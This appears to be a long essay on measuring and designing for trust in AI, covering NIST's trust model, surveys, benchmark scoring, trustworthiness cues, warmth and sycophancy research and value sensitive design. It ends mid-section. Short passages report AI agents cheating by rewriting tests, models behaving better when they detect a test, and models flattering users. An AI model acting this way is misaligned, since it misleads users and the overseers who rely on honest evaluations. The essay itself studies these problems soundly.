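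The draft's calculation covers only accuracy. Adding up all nine characteristics gives about 0.07 for the diagnostic system and 0.29 for the music recommender. This also shows some odd features of the model. At risk 10, a perfect system would score 0.1, so the doctor could never trust a diagnostic system as much as the student may trust a recommender that scores zero on privacy, objectivity and accountability. The diagnostic system also scores zero on accountability, which the doctor weights at 10 out of 10, but this lowers the total by only 0.015.

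In the equation, some improvements also increase trust far more than others. Raising the diagnostic system's accuracy from 90% to 100% would increase the doctor's trust by about 2%. Raising its usability from, say, 0.5 to 0.8 would increase trust by 60%, so a company that took the model literally would focus on interface design.

Stanton and Jensen call the equation illustrative and say that how to rate risk is still an open question, so treating these results as predictions would be unfair. The more serious objection is to the model's aim. Os Keyes, who studies gender, data and technology, argues in Real Life's *Standard Evasions* that NIST never asks whether the systems are worth trusting. If mistrust comes from users' perceptions, the remedy is to change those perceptions, and the algorithm needs to change only as far as that helps to shift them.

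Keyes also objects that the model contains one user and one system, and leaves out the company that built the system and whatever else that company wants from it. Keyes and two colleagues interviewed trans people about voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri. The interviewees expected the assistants to work, but worried about what Amazon and Apple were doing with their data. Making the assistants more reliable would not have addressed that worry, because it would also have made the data collection more reliable. Using a system doesn't prove that someone trusts it either, since people whose employer tracks their work with software may be "trapped" rather than trusting.

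NIST has a partial defence, because Stanton and Jensen distinguish a system's trustworthiness from users' perception of it, and present their draft as a complement to separate work on trustworthiness itself. Studying perceptions is fine as long as somebody else studies the systems. But they also write that people's reliance on AI systems "implies that they are deemed trustworthy to some degree", which is the inference Keyes rejects. They hope their research will promote the "use and acceptance" of AI, but users' acceptance is good only if the systems deserve it. NIST withdrew the draft on 4 January 2023 and published the AI Risk Management Framework the same month. The framework treats the characteristics as properties of the system, not of the user's opinion of it.

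### Asking 48,000 people

Population surveys measure stated trust on a much larger scale. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, conducted by a University of Melbourne team with the consulting firm KPMG. The respondents belonged to representative research panels in each country and answered online between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. Everett and colleagues criticise this survey for its single overall figure.

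According to The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*, 46% of people were willing to trust AI systems, 83% expected a wide range of benefits from AI, and 70% thought it needed regulation. Australians were the least likely to think the benefits outweigh the risks, at 30%. Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* reports that trust was highest in emerging economies.

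University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* says that more than half of people are "unwilling to trust AI". That is the other 54%, but someone with no settled view is neither willing nor unwilling to trust AI. A combined questionnaire score hides the same difference. The answers are also nearly two years old, and the products people now associate with "AI" can do far more.

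### Trusting less than they use

In the same survey, 66% of people said they used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it. So between 20% and 54% of respondents use AI regularly without being willing to trust it, depending on how much the two groups overlap.

This survey result is good evidence that regular use and stated trust are different things, so inferring one from the other is unreliable. It also counts against the policy argument that people won't use AI until they trust it. Baltes and colleagues criticise the inference from use to trust, or the reverse, in research on programming assistants, and note that employees of companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon co-wrote some of that research.

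According to The New Times, the survey also found that 66% rely on AI output without evaluating its accuracy and 56% make mistakes in their work because of AI. The survey's figures don't show that people who distrust AI use it anyway without checking it, because the percentages may describe different groups. A question about mistakes at work makes sense only for people who have jobs, and Melbourne Business School reports separately on more than 32,000 workers, 58% of whom intentionally use AI at work. Even within one group, the people who don't check the output could be mostly those who trust AI.

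The gap between trust and use doesn't show that people are inconsistent either. Someone can distrust AI with medical questions and use it every day to shorten emails. Others have an employer who expects them to use it. Not checking the output can also be sensible for a low-stakes task, such as suggesting a name for a cat. Checking matters when an error would do serious harm and be hard to notice, but a general question about habits can't identify those cases. The survey also can't measure overreliance, because that requires knowing when the output was wrong. The 56% who report mistakes suggest that some people check too little, but people also made mistakes at work before AI, and the figure doesn't show whether they now make more.

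All of these answers are self-reports, including those about behaviour. Melbourne Business School says almost half of people who use AI at work admit to using it inappropriately, and presumably some others do so without admitting it. People may also use AI without noticing, for example when it sorts their search results.

Experiments can observe behaviour directly, and some find a similar gap. Everett and colleagues cite a cross-cultural study in which people said they trusted AI advisers on moral questions less than human ones, but changed their minds about equally after advice from either. People also sometimes say they trust a system and then don't use it. A hospital that wants to know whether nurses follow its triage tool should look at the records of what they did, but those records won't show whether the nurses were right to follow it. Raees and Papangelis point out that judging that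 requires separate measures of appropriate reliance.

### Scoring systems and adding up the scores

Testing measures the system directly rather than through people's opinions of it. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results, so testers can give different systems the same test. A benchmark for trustworthiness usually has several parts, because trustworthiness covers several properties. For accuracy, the testers might count correct answers. For fairness, they might change a patient's sex or ethnic group in otherwise identical records and count how often the answer changes. For privacy, they might try to make a system reveal personal data and count the failures.

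Buyers find a list of separate scores awkward, so testers often combine them into one. They put all the scores on one scale, weight each property and add up the results. The NIST equation does the same with its nine characteristics, but its weights come from the user.

The choice of weights can decide which system wins. In this invented example, two triage tools have scores out of 100 for three properties.

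| | Tool P | Tool Q |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95 | 85 |
| Equal accuracy across groups of patients | 70 | 80 |
| Privacy | 60 | 90 |
| Total if the weights are 80%, 10% and 10% | 89 | 85 |
| Total if the weights are 60%, 20% and 20% | 83 | 85 |

If the other two properties are weighted equally, Tool P wins when accuracy gets more than two thirds of the total weight, and otherwise Tool Q wins. Further testing cannot settle which weights are right, because the disagreement is about how much privacy to give up for accuracy. An emergency doctor and a patient with an embarrassing illness might reasonably disagree about that.

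The common scale matters as much as the weights. If the testers keep the weights at 60%, 20% and 20% but give the best tool on each property 100 points and the worst 0, Tool P gets 60 points and Tool Q gets 40, which reverses their ranking. If a third tool is then added with an accuracy of 45 and middling scores for the rest, Tool Q's accuracy score rises from 0 to 80 points, because its accuracy is now much closer to the best tool's than to the worst's. Tool Q then wins by 88 to 60, so adding a weak third tool has changed which of the other two comes first.

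An average also lets a strength make up for an unrelated weakness. A tool that leaked every patient's record could still get 80 points under the first set of weights if it was accurate enough and treated all groups alike. Testers can prevent this by setting a minimum for each property. If the minimum were 65, Tool P would fail on privacy however accurate it was. Somebody still has to choose the minimum, but a hospital can see that choice and dispute it more easily than it can dispute a total of 83.

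The simplest remedy is to publish the separate scores. A hospital can then apply its own weights, and a reader can see whether slightly different weights would produce a different winner.

### Measuring how often agents cheat

Some tests measure conduct instead of ability. Testers can count how often an AI agent cheats, meaning that it gets credit for a task without doing it as intended. For example, an agent told to fix a program so that it passes a set of tests might rewrite the tests instead.

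Suppose, using invented figures, that one agent cheats in 1% of runs and another in 60% on the same tasks. A buyer can compare how often the two fail people in this one way without first deciding how to weigh honesty against accuracy or privacy.

Buyers can also use a cheating rate to learn about cheating that users may be unable to report. An agent that cheats without being caught appears to have succeeded, so users might give it a higher trust score than an honest agent that reports that it couldn't finish the job.

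Even a low rate of cheating can be too high. If a company gave the better agent 500 tasks a day and the 1% rate carried over, the agent would cheat about five times a day. Honesty on these tasks also doesn't show that an agent is good at any particular job, so a hospital would still have to test how well the agent ranks patients.

### From the laboratory to the ward

The main weakness of all such tests is that the rate may not hold in real use. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) claims in its full title that "a new evaluation ecosystem is necessary" to understand AI's effects in the real world. Developers test the triage tool on tidy records, for example, but nurses on a busy night may leave gaps in theirs. Nurses may also learn to describe symptoms in whatever way gets the recommendation they want.

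Rare failures are hard to find even with realistic test cases. If a tool makes no dangerous mistakes in 300 cases, its true rate of dangerous mistakes could still plausibly be as high as 1%, since a tool with that rate would get through 300 cases without one about 5% of the time. In a department that sees 200 patients a day, a 1% rate would mean an average of two dangerous mistakes a day.

Unlike a blood-pressure monitor, an advanced model may detect that it is being tested, and some models have generated text expressing that suspicion during tests. If a model behaves better when it detects signs of a test, its results will be too favourable, and only a more realistic test could show by how much.

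A hospital can reduce most of these problems by running the triage tool silently for a few months before anyone uses it. The software makes a recommendation for every patient, the nurses don't see it, and staff later compare it with what happened to the patient. This tests the current version on the hospital's own patients and records, but it doesn't show how nurses will behave once they can see the recommendations.

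The hospital then has good reason to ask the nurses as well, preferably for something it can check. It could ask how many of the next 100 toddlers the tool will rank correctly, rather than for a trust score out of 7. If the nurses say 90 but the tool ranked 70 of 100 correctly in the silent trial, they trust it too much with toddlers, and the hospital can show them the 30 cases the tool got wrong.

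## Design features that change trust without changing trustworthiness

A supplier can change how much nurses trust its triage tool without changing the software that ranks patients. Showing nurses the cases the tool got wrong would bring their trust closer to what the tool deserves. A friendlier tone in the recommendations or a badge in the corner of the screen might change their trust just as much without helping them judge the rankings.

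### Trustworthy but not trusted

Giacomo Zanotti, one of the philosophers who defended the notion of trustworthy AI against the category objection, does not want developers to aim for trust. In *AI systems should be trustworthy, not trusted* (2025), he gives three reasons:

- Trust is a complex psychological phenomenon. It responds to many contextual and non-rational factors that may have little to do with whether a system is trustworthy.
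- Some common ways of getting people to trust AI are ethically questionable and hard to reconcile with the aims of trustworthy AI.
- People who trust a system may stop monitoring it, although its risks are not negligible and often largely unknown.

Trust does respond to quality when people can see it, as in the experiments by McGrath and colleagues and Scharowski and colleagues. But it also responds to other things, and users may not know what has changed their trust.

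The ethical objection to increasing users' trust depends on the method, and it does not apply to a supplier who wins trust by publishing honest test results. OwnYourAI, a firm that summarises the paper for businesses, gives human-like design as its example of an objectionable method, because this often involves partial deception. Manzini et al. (2024) warn that developers may use human-like cues to exploit users' vulnerabilities, and that users who trust an assistant too much may tell it private things or fall victim to manipulation. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) holds designers responsible for violating norms of honesty and respect if their choices encourage over-reliance or emotional attachment and this leads to deception.

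The worry about monitoring is the most serious of the three, because it applies even if the supplier is honest and the system is good. A nurse who stopped checking after a year of sound recommendations might not notice that last night's update had made the tool worse. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) uses Shaw and Nave's term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny and letting it override one's own judgement. A nurse who thinks a child looks gravely ill but drops the thought on seeing a recommendation of level 4 has surrendered in this sense, whereas one who lets software calculate a dose from the child's weight has only handed over some arithmetic.

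But people don't need to monitor everything they depend on. Hardly anyone checks a pocket calculator's answers, for example. Zanotti's argument is strongest for systems whose faults nobody has identified yet.

*Caveat Usor* describes "trust enthusiasts", who say that developers should build trustworthy AI and that people can and should then trust it. Zanotti accepts the first claim and rejects the second.

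### From a system's properties to a user's judgement

In *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, Liao and Sundar propose a model called MATCH to explain how people's trust in a system can differ from what the system merits. The name refers to the AI model's attributes, the affordances that convey trustworthiness cues, and the heuristics people apply to those cues.

The attributes that make a system trustworthy are its ability, the intentions behind it and the integrity of its process. Users can't observe any of these directly. Even a published accuracy figure is only an estimate from test data. Users therefore rely on cues, which come from what the AI produces, from transparency features such as error rates and explanations, and from the interaction itself, including the layout and what other users say.

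People can process a cue systematically, by weighing the information in it, or apply a heuristic, a rule of thumb that gives a quick answer. They tend to use heuristics when they lack time, knowledge or motivation, so the same cue may help an expert and mislead a novice. Liao and Sundar imagine an app called HealthChecker, which suggests diagnoses to a patient, Eric, and sends them to his doctor, Jessie. If the app displayed a chart of the symptoms that counted most toward a diagnosis, Jessie could compare it with what she knows about the disease, while Eric might notice only that there was a chart.

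The rules of thumb below come from the research that Liao and Sundar review. The last column applies them to the triage tool.

| Cue | Rule of thumb | How it could mislead a nurse |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator's badge | Authorities know what they are talking about | The regulator inspected the supplier's paperwork and never tested the tool |
| An explanation beside each recommendation | A system that can explain itself is capable | The nurse sees that there is an explanation but doesn't read it |
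| An explanation full of numbers | Numbers are a sign of intelligence | The numbers are precise and wrong |
| A recommendation that matches the nurse's own view | A system that agrees with me is good | The nurse started work last week |
| Praise from other users | So many people can't be wrong | Most of them were copying one another |
| The fact that a machine produced it | Machines are more reliable than people | A tired colleague typed in the wrong blood pressure |

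These rules are often useful. If an experienced nurse usually judges urgency correctly, a tool that usually agrees with that nurse is probably a good one. Liao and Sundar want designers to make the rules more accurate, and don't expect users to give them up. For example, people's first encounter with a system strongly affects how they judge it later, so a designer could show them its error rates when they first log in.

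People also commonly rely on irrelevant cues. Liao and Sundar cite a survey by Fogg in which 2,500 people commented on the credibility of websites and mentioned the look of the design most often.

MATCH is a conceptual model that combines earlier theories, and Liao and Sundar illustrate it but don't test it. Others have since applied it to real users, including GitHub Copilot users in *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025). The model covers only the attitude of trust, so it doesn't predict whether a nurse who trusts the tool will follow its advice.

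### Warranted cues and expensive cues

Liao and Sundar call a trustworthiness cue warranted if it meets three conditions:

- Truthfulness: the developer uses it without meaning to deceive.
- Relevance: it reflects the system's ability, intentions or process. Evidence from outside, such as an audit, can count.
- Calibration: it leads the intended users to judge that property accurately.

Researchers can test whether a cue is calibrated with the kind of experiment Jacovi and colleagues propose for warranted trust. Such experiments are expensive, so Liao and Sundar offer a rough guide. A cue is more likely to be calibrated if users are able and willing to think it through, or if it doesn't trigger a poorly supported rule of thumb.

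A truthful, relevant cue can still lead users to misjudge a tool. Suppose a supplier correctly reports that its tool is right for 95% of adults, and nurses wrongly assume that this holds for toddlers. Designers also can't remove irrelevant cues altogether, since every screen has some visual design. Liao and Sundar suggest making these cues less prominent while users are still forming an opinion, or telling users that the design came from a template.

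Truthfulness is the hardest condition for a user to check, because it depends on what the developer intended. Liao and Sundar borrow a solution from evolutionary theory. Animals often gain by exaggerating their qualities, so a signal remains believable only if an animal without the quality lacks the resources to produce it. Liao and Sundar therefore want the industry to prefer "expensive" cues, which require real investment from the developer. Their examples include comprehensive documentation, a record of successful audits, and certification by an established review board.

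A cue that is easy to fake carries little information. Suppose 100 triage tools are on sale, of which 50 are accurate and 50 are not. Printing "clinically proven" on the box costs nothing, so all 100 suppliers do it, and a hospital that buys a tool with this slogan still has a 50% chance of getting an accurate one. Now suppose an independent laboratory tests all the tools and certifies those that pass, which are 45 of the accurate ones and 5 of the others. A hospital that buys a certified tool then has a 90% chance of getting an accurate one. The certificate is informative because accurate tools are nine times as likely as the others to have it, whereas both kinds are equally likely to carry the slogan.

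A cue is informative if it costs more to a supplier whose system is bad. One example would be a promise to pay compensation for every heart attack a tool misses, because the supplier of an inaccurate tool would soon pay out a lot. Liao and Sundar define expense too broadly for this purpose. They count any investment of development work, time or infrastructure, and they rate a user-friendly display of explanations as more expensive than an accuracy figure. But such a display might take six months to build whether the tool is accurate or not, so a rich supplier with a bad tool can afford one.

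Liao and Sundar acknowledge that small companies may be unable to afford expensive cues. A hospital would see no difference between a start-up that has an excellent tool but no money for certification and a company that failed the test.

### Training a model to sound warm

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) defines a model's warmth as the degree to which its outputs lead users to infer good intentions. By this definition, warmth is a trustworthiness cue. The experiment tested whether developers can change a model's tone without affecting the substance of its answers, as they usually assume.

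The researchers started with real conversations between people and chatbots, 1,617 of them according to an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). They rewrote the chatbots' replies to sound warmer while trying to keep the content the same, then trained five language models on the result. Human raters agreed that the retrained models sounded warmer. The researchers then asked the original and warm models up to 500 questions from each of four sets, covering trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

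The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the originals on all four question sets. The error rate rose by 7.43 percentage points on average, and by 8.6 points on the medical questions. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. When users added a false belief, for example that London is the capital of France, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. When users said they were sad, the gap was 11.9 points. The researchers' abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, well above these averages.

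To check whether retraining itself caused the damage, the researchers also trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies. Those models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on one test. A buyer who looked only at those tests would have missed most of the damage. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had similar but weaker and less consistent effects.

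Ibrahim and colleagues measured accuracy, not users' trust. *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them* suggests, by its title, that trust would have gone up. If both findings hold for the same systems, a warm tone makes people trust a model more while making it less accurate, which is worse than trust being unrelated to accuracy. Confirming this would require measuring trust and errors in one experiment.

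The five models also date from 2024. The researchers conclude only that warmth and accuracy may not be independent "by default", which leaves open whether a developer who trained for both could achieve both.

### Flattery

Sycophancy is the tendency of AI models to agree with users or flatter them too much. In Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, 11 models endorsed what users had done about 50% more often than people did. The researchers also tested models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but on average the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases.

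The researchers then studied how people react to such answers. In one experiment, 804 people read about a dispute from the forum and imagined they were the writer. Some saw an AI reply that took the writer's side, and the others saw one that agreed with the community. In another, 800 people spent eight rounds talking with a chatbot about a conflict from their own lives. The researchers had told the chatbot to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified.

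People trusted the flattering versions more in both experiments. Their confidence in the AI's capability and reliability was 6% higher in the reading experiment and 8% higher in the live chat, and their belief in its morality and integrity was 6% and 9% higher. In the live chat, each kind of trust rose by less than half a point on a scale from 0 to 7. People also rated themselves 13% more likely to use the flattering versions again for similar questions. Those who had talked to the flattering version in the live chat considered themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends.

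These figures measure stated trust and intentions, not whether anyone came back or relied on the advice. In the reading experiment, people put more trust in the reply that contradicted the community's verdict, so if that verdict was correct, trust clearly moved in the wrong direction. The live chat is harder to interpret because nobody knew who had been right in those conflicts, and the comparison chatbot was instructed to find fault. A chatbot that criticises someone who did nothing wrong deserves less trust, so unfair criticism may account for part of the difference. A chatbot that judged each conflict on its merits would have been a better comparison.

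In three experiments with 2,405 people, published in *Science* in 2026, Cheng and colleagues reported that even one conversation with a flattering chatbot made people less willing to take responsibility. People apparently didn't notice the flattery. Some described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair", and its users mentioned objectivity about as often as users of a critical version did.

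### Human-like presentation

In the reading experiment, Cheng and colleagues also had an AI model rewrite each reply to sound like a close friend, with phrases such as "I'm here for you", while keeping the content the same. The friendly tone didn't change whether people thought they were in the right, but it modestly raised their belief in the AI's morality and integrity. Friendliness and flattery together raised that belief by less than the sum of their separate effects. Since the advice was the same in both styles, its quality can't explain the extra trust.

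Human-likeness doesn't always increase trust. *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), a study of AI personality, reports that participants' trust rose and attributes part of the rise to their treating the agent as a human partner. Its evidence is participants' comments, which are weaker evidence than a comparison with a more machine-like version. *Could More Human-Like AI Undermine Trust?*, from INSEAD Knowledge, says people may trust AI less if it seems to have more agency. *Humanlike AI design increases anthropomorphism* (2025), cited in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), reports that the effects of human-like design on trust differ around the world. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* calls the relationship "not straightforward".

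The effect of humanlike features on trust may depend on the task. Someone who wants comfort may like an assistant that seems to have feelings, while a passenger might be alarmed by a car that seems to have plans of its own. A designer who gives the triage tool a first name therefore can't be sure that nurses will trust it more. The name also gives them no good reason to, because it doesn't affect how well the tool ranks patients.

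### Explanations a reader can check

Experiments on explanations have often measured reliance, which is closer to what a hospital cares about. In one of three that Lumbroso summarises, Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct, and didn't help them distinguish good recommendations from bad ones.

In 2023 Chen and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier study, got the same result when an explanation showed how much weight the AI gave to each feature of a case. In that study, though, explanations that used examples improved people's decisions. In a 2025 study of language models, Kim and colleagues again found that explanations increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike. People got better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they had a source to check or could notice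 an inconsistency.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* found that examples don't always help. Lumbroso emphasizes whether an explanation gives the reader something to check. Suppose the triage tool recommends level 2 "because of the patient's overall risk profile". A nurse can do little more than decide whether to believe it. If the tool's reason is that the patient's temperature is 40 degrees, the nurse can check that with a thermometer.

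A developer can make a language model's explanations longer or more confident by adding one line to its instructions. Neither change gives the user anything more to check. The developer of a bad model can add the same line, so the length and confidence of an explanation are poor evidence that a model is trustworthy.

### Admitting uncertainty

A system can produce a phrase such as "I'm not sure about this one" as easily as a confident phrase, even though admitting doubt seems like the opposite of a sales technique. The phrase's value depends on where the system uses it.

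Suppose a triage tool makes 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong, and flags 20 of the 100 as uncertain. The nurses reassess the patients in those 20 cases and, for simplicity, always reach the right answer. They accept the other 80 recommendations.

| | The tool is unsure at random | The tool is unsure mostly when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations among the 20 it is unsure about | 4 | 12 |
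| Wrong recommendations among the other 80 | 16 | 8 |
| Patients ranked correctly after the nurses' checks | 84 | 92 |

The two versions of the tool appear equally uncertain and give the nurses the same amount of extra work, but one leads to three times as many corrected mistakes. Nurses who never learned the outcomes might trust both equally. A supplier who wants to show that its tool's uncertainty warnings are useful should publish the error rates for outputs with a warning and for those without one.

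A tool that showed an uncertainty warning for every patient might reduce the supplier's legal risk, but it would not help the nurses. They would have to reassess all 100 patients, or would learn to ignore the warning.

### Labels

A certification label is meant to spare buyers from doing their own tests. Liao and Sundar expect it to work mainly through the authority heuristic, and they list certification among the expensive cues that are hard to use deceptively. They base this on theory, not on an experiment with labels.

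A label's value depends on what the certifier examined. A nurse who sees a badge for meeting the European quality management standard might assume that the tool ranks patients accurately. Labels that name the property tested and the patients, such as "tested for accuracy on children under five", are less likely to cause this mistake.

An experiment on labels could also easily mislead. Suppose researchers show nurses an accurate tool and an inaccurate one, each with and without a badge, and the badge raises trust in both by 10 points out of 100. This would show that the nurses respond to the badge whatever the tool's quality. It wouldn't show that badges are harmful outside the laboratory, because a competent certifier, unlike the researchers, would consider quality when awarding them. In the example of the 100 triage tools, 45 of the 50 certified tools were accurate, so nurses who put more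 trust in certified tools would usually be right. A hospital needs to know both how strongly people react to a label and how much better the labelled products are.

### The case for some trust

Policymakers argue that people won't benefit from AI they don't trust enough to use, and part of this argument holds despite Zanotti's criticism. If a trustworthy triage tool would catch ten serious cases a month that nurses miss, and the nurses ignore it, ten patients a month are worse off.

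Zanotti could answer that nurses can use a tool without trusting it. The hospital could ask them to make their own assessment before reading the recommendation, then explain any disagreement in writing. That would keep much of the benefit and keep the nurses alert. It is less practical for products that people choose freely, since nobody can make people who use a health app at home fill in a form. *Reciprocal trust and distrust in artificial intelligence systems* adds that some distrust, meaning vigilance, can benefit society if people channel it through proper oversight.

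Designers also cannot avoid affecting trust, because even a plain grey screen or a missing explanation is a cue. They can choose cues that would look worse if the system got worse, such as an up-to-date error count, or cues that would look the same. Choosing the first kind would sometimes increase trust and sometimes reduce it. Zanotti's objection to making trust the goal would not apply to that choice, because the goal would be accurate judgement.

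### What a seller gains

A seller has little reason to choose a cue that reduces trust. Kara complains that people have stopped asking whether a system should be trusted and now ask how to make users want to trust it, so trust becomes a user experience problem.

A model can become more flattering without anyone at the company intending to deceive users. Cheng and colleagues point out that developers train models partly on users' immediate satisfaction. If people rate flattering answers higher, as they did in both experiments, training on those ratings will tend to produce more flattery. The developer then sees that people like the product and want to come back, and has little incentive to find out why.

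Honest warnings can put a seller at a disadvantage. If two suppliers' triage tools are equally bad with toddlers, and only one supplier says so on the first page of its brochure, a hospital comparing the brochures may well choose the other. A more suspicious buyer would take silence as a bad sign, but that works only if the buyer knows the supplier has tested the tool on toddlers, and a supplier that prefers not to know can skip the test.

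The incentive is weaker when buyers can discover faults and make the seller pay for them. A hospital can run a tool silently for a few months before signing a contract, and it has lawyers who can pursue the seller over faults. Someone who asks a chatbot whether they were right to shout at their sister has neither advantage. Users do sometimes object. Cheng and colleagues mention a public backlash against an update that made GPT-4o "overly sycophantic". People noticed that flattery because it was obvious, but participants in the experiments called a flattering chatbot fair.

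Cheng and colleagues hope that people will like flattery less once someone points it out, much as they lose trust in a friend whose praise turns out to be insincere. They suggest warnings in the interface and better education about AI, and they want developers to judge models by longer-term benefits as well as momentary preferences. If only one company did this, it might lose users to a more flattering rival.

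Rules that apply to every supplier avoid this problem. Liao and Sundar want the industry to regulate how developers use trustworthiness cues. If every supplier of triage tools had to publish error rates for each age group, measured in the same way, an honest supplier would no longer lose the sale for admitting that its tool is bad with toddlers. The hospital would see that the competing tool has the same weakness, and both suppliers would have a reason to fix it.

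## What analysing trust as a value in design would involve

A rule that makes suppliers publish error rates for each age group helps only because somebody first worked out that age matters. Users of another product might need to know something different, which a designer can't discover from a list of good properties. Value sensitive design is a method for finding out what those users need to know. *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, by Friedman, Kahn and Borning, defines a value broadly as whatever people "consider important in life", which can include friendship, clean air or morning tea. Designers who use the method study such values throughout a project, through three kinds of investigation.

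### Concepts, people and machinery

In a conceptual investigation, designers identify the people a technology affects, including those who never use it, and the values at stake. They decide how to weigh those values when they conflict. They also define each value, as Friedman, Kahn and Howe did for trust online, drawing on Baier. They proposed that people trust when they believe that others who could harm them would not do so. To judge whether to trust, a person must consider what harm is possible, whether the others have goodwill, and which harms would fall outside the relationship. For example, an online seller who mails an empty box has betrayed the buyer, but one whose parcel burns in a warehouse fire has not.

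An American advisory board had used the word differently in its 1999 report, *Trust in Cyberspace*. The board called a system trustworthy if it performed as expected on correctness, security, reliability, safety and survivability. Friedman and colleagues respected the report but thought of trust as a relationship between people, sometimes with machines in between. Because of this difference, if two teams set out to "design for trust" in an auction site, one might improve the encryption while the other helps buyers find out how a seller treated earlier customers.

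In an empirical investigation, designers study people through interviews, surveys, observation or experiments. They might compare what users say with what they do, or ask what an organisation's managers have to gain. In a technical investigation, they study the technology itself. Some office video systems, for instance, blur the picture, which gives workers more privacy but makes it harder for their colleagues to see who is in.

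Friedman and colleagues illustrate the method with a project on cookies, the small files that websites store on people's computers. The value in question was informed consent, which the researchers divided into five conditions: the site discloses benefits and harms, the user understands them, nobody forces the user, the user is capable of consenting, and the user has a clear chance to refuse. They then checked how well two popular browsers had met these conditions since 1995. Cookies had become more visible, but in 1999 a newly installed browser still accepted all of them without telling the user.

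The researchers altered a browser so that a coloured entry appeared at the side of the screen whenever a site stored a cookie. In trials, they found that their definition was incomplete. People who face constant requests for consent stop reading them, so a browser could meet all five conditions and still not obtain real consent. They therefore added a sixth condition, minimal distraction.

### Trust as an item on a list

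Friedman and colleagues also publish a list of values that technology often affects, with a working definition of each. Trust is on the list, along with privacy, autonomy, informed consent and freedom from bias. Critics within the field object that designers who start from such a list tend to find the values on it and miss others that the people they study would have named. Some want designers to discover values through fieldwork. Others would keep the lists but treat them as prompts and state the setting in which each arose.

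Suppose a team designing software for renewing passports looks up "privacy" and "trust", and interviews older applicants about only those two values. It might never learn that many applicants mainly want to manage without asking their children for help. The team could then build a feature that calls in a relative whenever something goes wrong, and find that applicants dislike it.

Putting trust on a list of good things also makes it look like something to increase. A designer who tries to increase trust may do a lot of harm if the system doesn't deserve it, whereas trying to increase freedom from bias seldom does harm.

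A list can remind designers of values they would otherwise miss. People rarely mention accountability in an interview until something has gone wrong, and designers who start without a list may notice only the values they already hold. Friedman and colleagues offer their list as part of a method that includes studying concepts and people, so the criticism applies mostly to designers who use only the list.

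### What designers intend and what users get

Philosophers of technology distinguish between intended values, which designers aim for, realised values, which use of the system brings about, and embodied values. A system embodies a value if designers built it for that value and its design makes proper use promote the value. A sea dike embodies safety. A bread knife can kill, but it does not embody killing, because nobody designed it for that. A single car crash doesn't show that the car's design was unsafe, since the driver may have misused the car.

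The distinction helps designers choose a remedy. Suppose the passport software shows applicants a page where they can check their details before it submits them. If even careful readers overlook a wrong birth date, the designers need to change the page. If careful readers spot it but most applicants press "confirm" without looking, the page may be fine and the designers could change when people see it. If the page reveals an applicant's address to a stranger on the bus, the designers have to consider privacy, a value they had left out. With AI, they also have to repeat their tests, because a system that adapts after its release can lose properties they built into it.

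Trust fits this scheme awkwardly. If developers build a flattering chatbot to win people's trust and it succeeds, the chatbot would seem to embody trust, though few people would approve. One solution is to count something as a value only if there is good reason to value it, whether or not people do. A designer who wants to count trust as a value then has to explain why it would be good for these people to trust this system.

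### What trust is good for

In *Trust in engineering*, Nickel says that trust has practical and epistemic value. Its practical value is partly intrinsic, since trusting and being trusted are part of being friends, neighbours or fellow citizens, and partly instrumental, since trust helps people cooperate. Its epistemic value depends on whether it is well grounded, since people should trust others only as far as those others are trustworthy or reliable. *The Value of Trust* also starts from why trust matters, and argues that trust should normally follow the evidence rather than go beyond it.

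Trust is part of friendship, and friends who demanded proof before lending each other a book would be missing that part. An applicant has no such relationship with passport software, so her trust in it is mostly a means of avoiding checking every step or travelling to an office. If she could check everything in ten seconds, she would lose very little by not trusting the software. Her trust in the passport office is a harder case, because relations between citizens and public servants may be valuable in themselves. An office that replaced all its clerks with software could save applicants time and still damage those relations.

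Nickel also suggests two conditions for justified trust in an automated system, and presents them as hypotheses:

- If the user knew what reasons influenced the system and thought about them, the user would recognise them as relevant and strong, given the user's own interests.
- The user has some support for expecting the system to do the task adequately. This might be experience with it, the judgement of well-informed colleagues, or a commitment by its makers to take the user's interests into account.

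Nickel's example is a recruiter who uses AI to pick promising job applicants. The software ignores sex, age and name to make the selection fair. A recruiter who thinks fairness requires affirmative action would reject this method, so the first condition fails even if the software works exactly as its developers intended.

Nickel's first condition takes account of the user's interests, which Jacovi and colleagues' contracts can leave out. But users can seldom check whether it holds, because it depends on what they would think if they had information they lack. The second condition is easier to check, but it is also easier to meet for poor reasons, since a colleague who recommends the software may only be repeating what another colleague said.

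Users therefore depend on designers to be honest about the grounds for trust. Nickel concludes that designers have a duty not to deceive people about these grounds, and may also have a duty to inform people about them. Nickel cites an experiment with a virtual driver that looked, acted and thought like the user. Nickel considers it manipulation for a designer to make an artificial agent copy a user's face and voice to gain trust if the resemblance neither gives the user a good reason for trust nor makes the system easier to use.

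### Who is vulnerable, and who can refuse

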